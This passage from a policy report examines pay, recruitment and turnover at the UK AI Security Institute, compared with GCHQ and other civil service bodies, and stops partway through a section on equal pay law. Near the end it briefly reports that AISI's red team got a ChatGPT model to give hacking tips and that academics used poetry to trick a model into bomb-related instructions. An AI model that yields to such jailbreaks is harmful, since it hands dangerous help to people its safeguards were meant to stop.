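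Departments also need skilled staff of their own to supervise suppliers. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), from a February hearing on technology suppliers, only 15 of the roughly 6,000 people in the government's commercial profession dealt with its 19 largest digital suppliers. Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues* suggests that the government was setting up a new centre with 24 experts, but that the committee thought this was too few for everything they had to do.

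This weakness is closely related to pay, because a department that can't recruit good engineers will struggle to judge whether a supplier's work is good or its price is fair.

### AISI's contract for AI specialists

AISI has also bought in specialists. It provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In April 2025 the department announced a £720,000 contract with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, to help produce the next edition (DSIT's *International Resource* (2025)). Mila would find, employ and pay the technical specialists to write it, as well as designers and proofreaders.

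DSIT awarded the contract without competition. It argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, whom ministers had appointed as chair, and that only his own institute could provide that accountability. The argument is fairly strong, but it means ministers in effect chose the supplier when they chose the chair.

The work was well suited to an outside organisation because it was due to last less than 11 months and needed experts whom AISI had no reason to keep afterwards. The purpose was to publish the knowledge, so it would not leave with the supplier. For the same money, AISI could have employed almost four level 7 researchers for a year, but it would have had to recruit them first.

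Contractors would be a riskier choice for AISI's main job of testing models, because the institute needs to build up experience from one model to the next and keep its unpublished tests secret. Civil servants must follow the business appointment rules when they leave, whereas the restrictions on a contractor would depend mainly on what AISI wrote into the contract.

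## Keeping cyber specialists at GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

GCHQ, the intelligence agency that intercepts communications and helps protect British networks, has been trying to retain technical specialists on public-sector pay for much longer than AISI has. Its public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises businesses and public bodies and helps them respond to attacks. The NCSC managed 430 incidents in the year to August 2024, 89 of them "nationally significant", according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

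### Who sets GCHQ's pay, and what the public can see

Treasury ministers have to approve GCHQ's pay awards every year, even those within the pay remit, which most departments don't need. The Cabinet Office rules require this for GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 because no Secretary of State has authority over their pay.

GCHQ can add recruitment and retention payments to its salaries. In The Register's *GCHQ wants to enlarge 'experienced' specialists' packages* (2012), the agency confirmed that the government had approved these payments but would not comment on individual amounts.

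Most of the published figures come from the Intelligence and Security Committee, nine MPs and peers who oversee the agencies and see classified papers. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) gives GCHQ's staff numbers but redacts its budget, staff costs and spending on contractors. The committee says that publishing separate figures for each agency would help hostile states work out the scale and focus of that agency's activities.

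The committee reports that the agencies' shared budget included £1.49 billion for staff pay in 2023-24. That is about £89,000 for each person at GCHQ, MI5 and MI6. The average salary is probably a good deal lower, because the total covers some other staff and may include employer pension contributions. The combined figure is also a poor guide to what a cyber specialist earns.

Adverts elsewhere in government are a better guide to current pay for similar skills. A national security technical architect could earn up to £77,220 in July 2026. AISI's level 5 salaries, which it also offers to security engineers, start 36 per cent above that. AISI's pay scale could therefore draw security engineers away from GCHQ as well as from industry.

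### Specialists leaving for industry

In evidence the committee published in July 2011, GCHQ's director, Iain Lobban, said he was losing "internet whizzes" to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. "I can't compete with their salaries," he said, according to BBC News' *GCHQ in Cheltenham struggles to keep 'internet whizzes'*.

Silicon UK's *GCHQ Boss Complains Of Cyber Brain Drain* reported that some cyber specialists were leaving GCHQ for three times the salary and a car. It also reported that GCHQ's 297 contractors cost an average of £145,138 a year each, compared with £44,534 for an employee. The comparison exaggerates the extra cost of a contractor, because the employees included junior and non-technical staff. Still, a tenth of the £43.1 million GCHQ was spending on contractors each year would have funded £10,000 retention payments for about 430 employees.

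The Intelligence and Security Committee urged GCHQ to see what it could do within existing pay limits, and suggested that the Cabinet Office consider American-style bonuses for specialist skills. The *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Annual Report 2010–2011* (2011) said that GCHQ already made retention payments and that these, along with the "unique appeal of the GCHQ mission", helped to keep leaver rates low.

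In April 2012 GCHQ admitted that it was losing critical staff with advanced cyber skills at up to three times its average rate of 3.4 per cent a year, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2011–2012*. The committee was worried about losing these specialists. At just over 10 per cent a year, a group of 100 would lose up to 42 people over five years, compared with 16 from a typical group of 100 GCHQ staff.

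Even the higher rate was well below the 19 per cent turnover at the Government Digital Service in 2015, though that figure included people whose fixed terms or secondments had ended. GCHQ had also increased its network defence staff by almost a third in two years, but the committee's report doesn't show whether the new staff were as experienced as those who left.

At the same time, GCHQ was paying other staff to leave because it had to cut its numbers to stay within budget. In 2010-11 it spent £23 million on early retirement for 255 of the 451 people who left that year. The other 196 were about 3.6 per cent of the workforce, so GCHQ's 3.4 per cent average probably also excluded early retirements.

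### The missing evidence on retention payments

The Intelligence and Security Committee called the loss of specialists "a matter of grave concern" and wanted a package of measures in place by April 2013. In the *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012), ministers acknowledged GCHQ's "continued and increasing difficulty", having emphasised thirteen months earlier how few people were leaving. They promised to identify a package well before the deadline.

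In the same response, the government welcomed the committee's conclusion that limits on public sector pay had helped the agencies maintain their capabilities on a frozen budget. This shows why it was reluctant to spend more, even though the same limits made it harder for GCHQ to keep its specialists.

The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Annual Report 2012-2013* (2013) answered 17 recommendations and conclusions, none of them about keeping specialists. The committee may have been satisfied with the package or had more urgent concerns.

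None of the three government responses gives the size of the payments, the number of people who received them or the leaving rate before and after. The evidence from 2012 is slightly discouraging, since GCHQ was already making retention payments when its specialists were leaving at three times the average rate. But more of them might have left without the payments.

### Missed recruitment targets

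GCHQ's workforce grew by 42 per cent between March 2011 and March 2024, from 5,306 to 7,549. But it has recently recruited far fewer people than it planned. The table uses the Intelligence and Security Committee's figures, which cover all types of staff and exclude students on short placements.

| Year | Original target | Reduced target | Recruits | Staff at end of year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
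| 2021-22 | 739 | None reported | 386 | 7,082 |
| 2022-23 | 820 | 601 | 586 | 7,162 |
| 2023-24 | 1,131 | 911 | 774 | 7,549 |

GCHQ reduced its recruitment targets in 2022-23 and 2023-24 because it lacked the capacity to recruit and vet enough people. In 2022-23 it recruited 234 fewer people than it had originally planned, and the lower target accounted for 219 of them. In 2023-24 it recruited 357 fewer, and the lower target accounted for 220. Higher salaries alone would therefore probably not have closed most of the gap, though they might have persuaded more candidates to wait for their clearance.

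The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* attributed an earlier fall in GCHQ's headcount partly to slow hiring, the pay gap with industry and the pandemic. MI5, whose staff also go through demanding security checks, beat its recruitment targets in 2021-22 and 2022-23 but missed its 2023-24 target of 797, recruiting 726 people. GCHQ's greater need for technologists may explain some of the difference between the agencies, but their vetting capacity may also have differed.

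The committee doesn't give a recent leaving rate for GCHQ, but a rough estimate from changes in headcount is that about 506 people left in 2022-23 (7 per cent of the workforce) and 387 in 2023-24 (5 per cent). Transfers and changes in working hours could distort these figures, and they don't show how many of the leavers were cyber specialists.

### Cyber vacancies in the rest of government

Other departments have also struggled to fill cyber roles. In January 2025 the National Audit Office identified skills gaps as the biggest risk to the government's efforts to improve its cyber resilience. Its report, *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, found that one in three cyber security roles was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023-24. In several departments, more than half of the cyber team's roles were vacant.

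Computer Weekly reported that the auditors also found 70 per cent of specialist security architects, who design protection for computer systems, were on temporary contracts. This is a poor result for the digital pay framework, which had covered security architects from the start. But many organisations had not joined it, and its early allowances of up to about £10,000 were small compared with what a contractor could earn.

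The 2026 extension to other cyber roles lets departments pay skill allowances to more of their security staff. It will probably do more to replace temporary workers than to fill vacancies, because departments usually have to fund the allowances from savings on contractors. The National Audit Office's one-in-three figure combines vacancies and temporary workers, so it doesn't show how much of the shortage the framework could fix.

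Pay is only part of the difficulty for departments too. UKAuthority's *MPs highlight gaps in Whitehall’s cyber resilience* reports that MPs criticised uncompetitive salaries and recruitment processes that made it hard to fill vacancies quickly. They wanted the Cabinet Office to estimate how many cyber vacancies departments needed to fill after the 2025 Spending Review, and to help fill them.

### What GCHQ offers besides pay

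GCHQ tries to reach people before they start a career elsewhere. In the three years to March 2024, it took on 602 students for short-term placements, compared with 1,746 other recruits. A placement lets the agency see how good a student is before offering a permanent job, but the Intelligence and Security Committee doesn't report how many students came back.

MI6's internship for intelligence officers provides slightly better evidence. Everyone on the 2023 scheme chose to take the agency's selection tests, and MI6 offered permanent jobs to those who passed. The committee redacted the numbers, and the posts were not specifically technical.

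The government has also supported the Cyber Security Challenge, which runs competitions and gives careers advice to people interested in cyber security. In its 2011 response, the government did not say how many of these people went on to work for GCHQ or any other employer.

In 2022-23 the three agencies widened the pool of possible recruits by no longer requiring applicants to have at least one parent who was British or from an approved country. GCHQ recruited 188 more people the following year, but the published figures do not link the increase to the new rule.

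GCHQ's most distinctive attraction is the work. Staff can legally break into foreign networks to gather intelligence, which they couldn't do at a private security company. The 2012 figures suggest this appeal is strong but limited. Cyber specialists left much faster than their colleagues, but about nine in ten stayed each year even though some could have tripled their pay elsewhere. Pensions, job security and reluctance to move from Cheltenham may also have kept them there.

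Lobban was considering a different approach, in which GCHQ would recruit and train specialists and employ them for a time, expecting to lose many of them to industry. Some would go to companies that worked closely with GCHQ, where they could still be useful to it. The Intelligence and Security Committee did not report any results, but the approach makes financial sense if people stay long enough. If a constant 10 per cent of specialists left each year, the average specialist would stay for about ten years.

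### What AISI can learn from GCHQ

AISI would find it harder to accept losing people this way, because it mostly hires researchers who are already experts. GCHQ can recruit new graduates, when the pay gap is likely to be smaller, and get several years of work from them before industry offers them much higher salaries. AISI usually has to compete with those salaries from the start. Six months of training would also take up a quarter of a researcher's two-year contract.

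AISI can train some of its staff, such as engineers who learn security on the job, and could probably recruit more of them at junior levels. But it also needs some people who can lead a team testing the most advanced models as soon as they join, which a new graduate can't do.

Even with its large allowance, AISI has a pay gap close to the one GCHQ faced in 2011. On a cautious estimate, industry could pay a leading researcher about two and a half times AISI's maximum, compared with the three times that Lobban described at GCHQ. GCHQ still kept most of its specialists, which is mildly encouraging for AISI, although AISI's staff may be more willing to leave.

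The attraction of exclusive work is probably weaker at AISI. A specialist who leaves GCHQ gives up work that is illegal almost anywhere else, whereas a researcher who leaves AISI can often continue similar research at a company, with more computing power. AISI does let researchers test unreleased models from several competing companies. That may matter a great deal to someone who wants to compare safeguards, but less to someone who mainly wants to build models.

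Former staff may also be less useful to AISI than they are to GCHQ. A former GCHQ specialist can help a company defend against attackers that GCHQ is watching. A former AISI researcher may join a company whose models AISI still has to test, and that company's interests can conflict with AISI's.

GCHQ's experience of measuring turnover applies much more directly to AISI. Its separate figure for cyber specialists gave the committee a much stronger case for action than its overall average would have. AISI would need similar evidence to argue for pay flexibility. It has about a hundred technical staff, so it could lose an entire team of five and still report turnover of only 5 per cent. It should therefore track departures by team and skill, and record what leavers were earning and where they went.

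If AISI needs more people with high-level clearance, vetting could also limit its hiring, whatever it pays. AISI can sometimes borrow expertise instead. The Intelligence and Security Committee reported that the intelligence agencies' joint science programme provided expertise and research funding to the government's AI Taskforce in 2023-24. Borrowing cleared specialists avoids new vetting, but takes them away from agencies that are short of people themselves.

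## What AISI's pay achieved: who joined and who left

AISI grew from a handful of researchers in 2023 to more than a hundred technical staff in 2026, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2026, though, its chief scientist left and its chief technology officer stopped working there full time. It is hard to say how much the technical allowance helped with hiring, because AISI does not appear to publish figures such as the share of candidates who accept its offers.

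### Growth in technical staff

The table shows the main official statements about the team's size. The first three come from progress reports listed on the AI Security Institute's website. As AI minister, Narayan (2026) gave the last figure in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

| Date | Official statement |
| --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | Research team's capacity has tripled since September |
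| 5 February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October |
| 20 May 2024 | More than 30 researchers |
| 12 October 2026 | "Over a hundred" technical experts |

The early reports give no starting figure, but it can be estimated. "More than 30" probably means between 31 and 39. Since 23 people joined between October and February, the team had at most about 16 researchers in October 2023, unless several left soon afterwards. A third of that is about five, so the team probably had no more than five in September.

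Growth then seems to have slowed. The 23 researchers joined in about 14 weeks, or roughly seven a month. The New York Times reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. If that figure counted only technical staff, AISI had added a net 65 or so in two years, or fewer than three a month. It may have become more selective or had more leavers to replace.

Some of the official figures are also imprecise or out of date. "Over a hundred" could mean 101 or 140. One page of AISI's website still put the number of technical staff at "over 30", above a list of posts that ran to December 2025. AISI doesn't seem to have published a target for technical headcount, so it is unclear whether a hundred is more or fewer than it wanted.

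Who AISI hired is a better test of its pay than how many people it hired, because it could have filled a hundred posts at much lower salaries by accepting weaker candidates.

### Where the senior staff came from

The table lists four senior technical leaders whose earlier jobs are documented. Most of the information comes from the AI Security Institute's own description of its leadership in November 2026.

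| Person | Earlier post | Role at AISI | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jade Leung | Led the governance team at OpenAI | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist | Left |
| Chris Summerfield | Leads a laboratory at the University of Oxford | Research director | In post |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | Research director | In post |

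This is an impressive list for a three-year-old government body. Mudigonda, for example, worked on AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses AI to invent algorithms. But we can learn little about the technical allowance from these four people, because AISI's £145,000 maximum does not apply to senior leaders and their pay doesn't appear to be public. Summerfield also seems to have kept his Oxford laboratory, so he may not have had to choose between AISI and another full salary.

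Evidence about staff below the most senior level is more limited. The New York Times reported that staff came from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies, but gave no numbers for each. It named one team leader, Xander Davies, an American who runs the red team. He chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

AISI can also announce hires before they start. In February 2024 it reported recruiting a leader from DeepMind, probably Irving. He had agreed in December 2023 to join but did not start until April 2024.

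In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) gave three reasons for joining: technical safety research was moving too slowly, too little effort was going into coordination between AI developers and society, and governments had a large part to play. In his first few days he helped word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. He didn't mention pay, which is weak evidence that it was unimportant to him, since people rarely discuss their salary in a public farewell.

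### How many gave up higher pay

According to The New York Times, some of the people who gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join AISI called their time there a "tour of duty", an American military term for a limited period of service.

The newspaper's claim that there were many such people is plausible, given what AI companies pay, but it is anecdotal. The newspaper didn't give a number, and "many" could mean ten people or fifty. It also didn't say whether they had left jobs that paid this much or turned down offers. Davies, for instance, seems to have joined soon after university, so he probably gave up future earnings.

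If the claim is true, it also complicates the case for the allowance. At the newspaper's exchange rate, $2 million is about £1.49 million, so a researcher who gave that up for an ordinary Grade 6 salary of £74,605 would lose about £1.41 million a year. AISI's largest allowance, £70,395, would cover only 5 per cent of that loss. Someone who accepts losing the other 95 per cent clearly has strong reasons for joining besides money.

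The allowance makes a much larger difference to people with more ordinary job options. A software engineer earning £120,000 at a British technology company would lose £72,645 a year by joining AISI on the level 4 base salary of £47,355. With the smallest level 4 allowance, the engineer would lose £35,000, about half as much. The allowance has therefore probably done more to attract good engineers and junior researchers than to attract the stars in the newspaper story.

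Even so, a researcher who was well paid before has to live on the new salary, and a home in London is easier to afford on £145,000 than on £74,605. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told The New York Times that he had a mortgage and that selling his Anthropic shares "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

Shares can be a larger sacrifice than salary. A researcher who leaves a company may have to give up shares they have not yet fully earned, and those shares can rise sharply in value. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. An early investor would have gained less than that because the company has since issued new shares, but no civil service allowance could make up for missing even a small part of such a rise.

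### Departures in 2026

Irving announced his departure some time after AISI published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit to research alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). By October he was co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) hearing. He had worked at AISI for two to two and a half years.

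Leung stepped back at the end of September, which the Cabinet Office attributed to "personal circumstances". She gave up two full-time jobs, as AISI's chief technology officer and as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. AISI reported recruiting a leader from OpenAI in autumn 2023, so she had probably been there for about three years.

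More money might not have kept Leung or Irving. Neither gave pay as a reason for leaving or went to an AI company, though the reasons people give in public are often incomplete. Both kept a connection with AISI, Leung as vice-chair and Irving, according to his farewell post, as an adviser.

Replacing them looks harder. In November, AISI's list of leaders included neither a chief scientist nor a chief technology officer, though AISI may have divided their work among its research directors. In October it was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors. Irving had asked experienced researchers in his farewell to "come and do my job".

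AISI's director changed as well. Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, was in charge in December 2025, and The New York Times called him interim director in May. Henry de Zoete, a technology investor and former Prime Minister's adviser on AI, had taken over by early September. The change is weak evidence about retention, because Beaumont's appointment was temporary. Nate Burnikell, who has been at AISI since the beginning, was still there at the end of November, as one of the two directors who wrote to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

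There seems to be no public record of where AISI's other leavers went, though some have probably joined the AI companies. The press covers leaders' departures but not engineers', so news reports are a poor guide to where the rest went.

### Turnover and length of service

Parliamentary answers and DSIT's accounts do not appear to give a turnover figure for AISI, and one would be hard to interpret because so many staff have had fixed-term appointments.

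If AISI had a hundred people on two-year terms, with start dates spread evenly, and everyone left when their term ended, 50 people would leave each year. Turnover would look bad, at 50 per cent, even though nobody had left early. If AISI had instead hired all hundred in January 2025, turnover would look good, at zero, in 2025 and 2026, and then the whole team would leave in January 2027.

It would be more useful to know what share of staff leave before their term ends, and what share accept when AISI offers them an extension or a permanent job. AISI would need to break both figures down by level and team.

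The present technical staff, about a hundred people, have served for roughly two years on average. This estimate assumes that 35 technical staff were there in May 2024, that all of them stayed, and that another 65 joined at a steady rate over the next two years. By November 2026 the 35 would have served about three years on average and the 65 about a year and a half. The true average is probably lower, because some early staff have left and their replacements have served for less time.

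That means AISI has had little time to show whether it can keep people, but it doesn't show how long people stay in total, which would require the leaving dates of former staff. Fifteen of the staff AISI appointed in 2025 have 24-month terms that expire in 2027, so AISI will soon find out how many of them want to stay.

### AISI's own view of its pay

The best evidence that the allowance has not solved the problem is AISI's mid-2026 advert for a pay and reward lead, in which it said it was trying to solve "complex and novel problems around pay, retention, and workforce competitiveness". The £44,620 post included work on the allowance and senior pay that was a priority for the director and chief technology officer.

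The person appointed would help create a "more competitive and coherent offer", which implies that managers thought the existing offer could be better on both counts. The appointee would also lead work on retention and assist a separate project lead for pay. Having two people work on pay in an organisation of this size suggests that its pay scale was not working smoothly.

A government body has little reason to advertise a retention problem it doesn't have, and the New York Times had also reported in May that recruiting was a challenge. Recruitment adverts do exaggerate, though, and a job fixing an urgent problem sounds more attractive than one running a satisfactory pay system. Any employer that had grown so quickly would also need someone to look after pay.

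AISI does not appear to have raised its pay since then. Its September advert for red-team researchers offered the same salary range as in October 2025. The chief technology officer who had made pay a priority has stepped back, and AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may have delayed any decision.

AISI had eight job listings open in October, at least four of them general expressions of interest. That doesn't suggest a severe staff shortage, but AISI could hire several people through one expression of interest, and it could be short of staff for posts it hadn't advertised.

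### Test results, and complaints about people and access

AISI's supporters can reply that its results show it has the people it needs. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its red team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to provide hacking tips in about six hours. AISI also published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts widely cited them.

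Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) make a similar case in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit AISI with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before their release. Several other countries' safety institutes use its testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also write that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Their source for this last point is not independent, because it is the Civil Service Commission's account of how it helped AISI to recruit.

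The results show that AISI's staff are good, since a weak team could not have tested Mythos properly in under a week. It is less clear whether AISI had to pay so much to get them, because researchers on ordinary academic salaries also find serious flaws in models. The New York Times, for example, reports that academics in Italy used poetry to trick a model into providing instructions related to bombs. AISI's work is broader and more sustained than that one experiment, but its findings alone don't prove that it needed to pay allowances to hire its staff.

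AISI's critics complain more about its access to models than about the quality of its staff. In May 2024 MPs praised its "impressive and growing" team and wanted the next government to keep empowering it to recruit, Research Professional News reported. Their "major concern" was that AISI could not examine companies' future models. Two years later a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the leading companies before they released models (Westminster Brief).

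That access was interrupted in September 2026, when the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It resumed after 17 days. Good staff give a company a reason to cooperate with AISI, but they can do little about a request from the company's own government. AISI's researchers also receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

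The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that the government must protect and strengthen both. It lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in Britain's system for AI safety. Higher pay would help with talent, but creating those powers would take legislation.

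AISI may also be short of people in jobs that bring no technical allowance. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to MPs' request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when the MPs were away. The delay may have been due to an overstretched office, the summer holidays or the change of director. Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry instead about the technical staff, whom they call AISI's "most critical asset". They want AISI to avoid overstretching these staff by taking on too many new tasks.

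### How to tell whether pay made the difference

To judge what its pay achieved, AISI would need to know what would have happened if it had offered ordinary salaries. It can't observe that directly, but the evidence in the table would help. AISI probably already has most of this evidence or could easily collect it.

| Evidence | What it could show | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of offers accepted, by level | Whether AISI loses people after choosing them | Apparently not |
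| Reasons for refusing an offer | Whether the obstacle was pay, location, a fixed term or something else | Apparently not |
| Exit interviews and next employers | Whether people leave for more money | Only for a few leaders |
| Applicants for similar posts on ordinary pay | Whether the work attracts good people without an allowance | Apparently not |
| Advertised salaries | How the offer has changed | Yes |

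Reasons for refusal are probably the most useful of these. Candidates who turn AISI down can be frank about the salary, whereas leavers may hold back because they want a reference. But refusals don't cover people who saw the advertised salary and never applied, so AISI should also ask researchers at AI companies why they haven't considered joining.

AISI could also test the effect of pay by comparing candidates on the border between levels 4 and 5. They are presumably similar in ability, but those placed in level 5 are offered at least £10,000 more. If the level 5 candidates accept much more often, pay matters at that point in the scale. AISI would need several years of data, because with 40 offers on each side of the border, a difference between acceptance rates of 70 and 80 per cent could easily be due to chance.

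AISI could also check whether acceptances at level 6 have fallen since 2023, since inflation has reduced the value of those salaries. A fall would suggest that the scale needs to rise, though AI companies' offers have probably changed over the same period.

The comparison with ordinary pay is the hardest to make fairly. AISI's policy and finance staff work towards the same goals without the allowance, but nobody is offering them millions of dollars to leave. Cloud engineers at the Government Digital Service (GDS) are a better match for AISI's engineers. If GDS gets equally good applicants with its smaller allowances, AISI may not need to pay so much for that kind of work. AISI's researchers have no similar comparison group, because no other department employs a large group of researchers on frontier AI.

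The allowance doesn't have to achieve much to be worth its cost. Paying the smallest level 5 allowance to a hundred people costs about £4.3 million a year, or 7 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget. If the allowance brings in only a quarter of the technical staff, AISI is spending about £174,000 a year on each of those recruits on top of ordinary salaries. That is a good price for someone who can find a dangerous flaw in a model before millions of people use it, though it is expensive for a cloud engineer.

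## Fairness: when specialists out-earn their colleagues and managers

AISI's technical allowance creates large pay differences between people in the same office. The table compares four posts in 2026. The top salary comes from AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff, and the others come from AISI's non-technical adverts and the Senior Civil Service pay ranges. The pension column uses the employer's contribution rate of 28.97 per cent. For technical staff, this rate applies only to base salary.

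| Post | Pay | Employer pension | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 7 researcher or engineer | £145,000 | £21,600 | £166,600 |
| Deputy director, minimum | £86,000 | £24,900 | £110,900 |
| Head of finance, minimum | £69,675 | £20,200 | £89,900 |
| Pay and reward lead | £44,620 | £12,900 | £57,500 |

A level 7 engineer earns just over twice as much as a new head of finance, or 1.85 times as much with pensions included. Even a head of finance on the £82,860 maximum would earn £62,140 less than the engineer.

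Some of these differences exist within a single grade. The pay lead who works on the technical allowance is a senior executive officer, a grade that seems to match AISI's level 4. A level 4 researcher earns at least £85,000, which is nearly twice the pay lead's salary and about 80 per cent more than the London minimum for a senior executive officer.

### Less pay for more responsibility

Civil service grades are supposed to reward responsibility, and the head of finance has a lot of it. The AI Security Institute wanted someone who had managed other managers to run two teams and help decide where large amounts of public money go, while a level 7 researcher might not manage anyone.

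Senior civil servants complained about this kind of pay gap when they gave evidence to the Senior Salaries Review Body, which advises on their pay. Some deputy directors called it "demoralising and fundamentally unfair" that junior staff in less demanding jobs earned more than they did, according to Civil Service World's *Departments get more Senior Civil Service pay freedom*. They were describing ordinary pay anomalies, not technical allowances.

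The overlap is still common. *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications* (Dunton, 2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of Grade 6 staff earn more than a deputy director's minimum salary, and that some officials think promotion isn't worth it. AISI is an extreme case, because its level 7 staff earn £27,200 more than a deputy director's maximum. To address this, the review body's *Forty-Eighth Annual Report on Senior Salaries* (2026) recommended higher minimum salaries and pay progression for senior staff, not lower pay for specialists.

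MPs have said little about fairness between colleagues. Parliamentary committees discussing specialist pay have mostly complained that it is too low to fill vacancies. Some press criticism is similar. Sifted quoted a critic who thought £75,000 far too little for a Grade 6 "head of ventures" who would set strategy on AI sovereignty and negotiate with companies such as Microsoft. About a week earlier, the government had won praise for offering other technologists up to £200,000. The government replied that the £75,000 salary was well within its established pay structure, which is true but doesn't address whether the salary is enough for the job.

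The complaint about responsibility is fair, but grades reflect responsibility for large teams and budgets better than a researcher's responsibility for judging whether a model is dangerous.

### Morale and teamwork

AISI's researchers depend on colleagues who receive no allowance. The head of finance, for example, has to collect feedback from researchers and keep improving the service they get. If finance staff feel undervalued and leave, researchers may wait longer for equipment and grants.

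The best evidence that pay gaps harm morale comes from senior civil servants. The review body found that external recruits to the Senior Civil Service earned 27 per cent more on average than those promoted from within. In another report, described in Civil Service World's *Cuts, churn and performance management*, it warned that holding down senior pay for long periods damages motivation, and said that some managers earned less than the people they managed.

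There is no comparable public evidence about AISI's non-technical staff. They may mind less than the deputy directors did, because many joined when AISI was already advertising its technical salaries. But they can easily see the difference in pay. The Civil Service Commission publishes the names of people whom departments appoint by exception on pay at or above the director minimum. A colleague can therefore sometimes tell that a particular person earns a six-figure salary, but the list doesn't explain why.

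### Departments outbidding each other

Pay for similar work can also vary widely between departments. The National Audit Office found differences of up to £56,000 among staff in the same specialist functions, such as digital or finance, and urged the Cabinet Office to review them, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office urged to review pay disparities of up to £56,000*.

Average salaries are a poor way to identify where specialists out-earn their colleagues and managers. The Institute for Government's *Civil service pay* gives a median salary of £55,810 at DSIT and £29,400 at the Home Office, but explains that most of the gap comes from the mix of grades, since the Home Office employs many more junior staff.

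A better comparison is between similar jobs. A senior developer at GDS who moved to level 5 at AISI would gain at least £14,505 a year on the same base salary, and the government as a whole would have no more engineers. This is the strongest complaint against AISI's pay scale, but it applies much less to researchers.

### Exceptions in place of general reform

The three main civil service unions agree that pay needs reform but represent different groups of staff. PCS, the largest, has many members in the lowest grades. Prospect represents specialists, and the FDA represents senior and middle-ranking officials.

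Prospect and the FDA want the government to pay specialists more. Prospect's deputy general secretary complained of "yawning gaps" with private employers (Prospect, *Civil Service pay remit begins to address recruitment and retention issues*, 2025). In May 2026, both unions were disappointed that staff below the Senior Civil Service would still have no regular way to move up their pay range (Markson, *Civil servants to get 3.5% pay rise*, 2026). The FDA welcomed the new approval route for small specialist groups but said it must be only the start. It also wants an independent review body to advise on pay for every grade (FDA, *Civil service pay award demonstrates government has "failed to grasp the nettle"*).

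The unions are right that exceptions have come before general reform. AISI has had its allowance since 2023, and most civil servants are still waiting for pay progression. But cancelling the allowance would barely help them, because it costs an estimated £4.3 million a year, less than £10 per civil servant. Raising it would affect close colleagues more, since the increase would normally come out of the same pay remit as their own rises.

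In 2026 the Cabinet Office created a separate exception for the lowest grades, called the Pay Compression Framework. If increases in the legal minimum wage have narrowed the pay gaps between a department's junior grades, the department can apply to exceed the remit to restore them, but it has to find the money in its existing budget.

### Disputes so far

No union appears to have started a formal dispute over AISI's pay, and no strike ballot in any department seems to have been specifically about digital allowances. That doesn't show that staff are content, since disputes are hard to organise in a small organisation with many people on fixed terms.

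The closest case is at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), where the PCS union rejected the 2025-26 pay offer. It complained that, for the second year running, DWP had directed money to senior executive officers, Grade 7s and specialists to make their pay competitive with other departments. According to PCS, more than 20,000 DWP staff were about to fall to the legal minimum wage.

Part of the argument was about an extra 0.5 per cent that departments could add to the normal limit of 3.25 per cent. PCS first said this money was for low pay and later said it was for "pay issues". The second description would make DWP's choice easier to defend. PCS also criticised DWP for not asking the Treasury to let it use another £6.6 million from its bonus budget.

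In a consultation in autumn 2025, 80.5 per cent of voters were willing to take industrial action, on a turnout of 52.3 per cent. The formal strike ballot closed in February 2026. *DWP pay ballot falls short of strike threshold* (Markson, 2026) reports that 85 per cent voted in favour, but turnout was below the legal minimum of 50 per cent, so PCS could not call a strike. The union blamed late post and said it would return to negotiations. DWP replied that its award followed the rules and balanced affordability with the need to recruit and retain staff.

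The dispute was about a general pay award, so it provides little evidence about whether staff accept allowances based on assessed skills. But it shows that low-paid staff may object strongly when specialists appear to get the money first.

### What equal pay law requires

A pay gap can be unfair without being unlawful. The Equality Act 2010 gives a woman the right to the same pay terms as a man who does equal work for the same employer, and the reverse, unless the employer can show that a "material factor" other than sex explains the difference. A claim has four main steps:

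1. The claimant names a colleague of the opposite sex as a comparator.
2. She shows that their work is equal. The jobs can be much the same, have the same rating in a job evaluation, or be of equal value in the demands they make, such as skill, effort and decision-making.
3. The employer proves the real reason for the pay difference. It loses if the reason is direct sex discrimination, such as paying less for "women's work".
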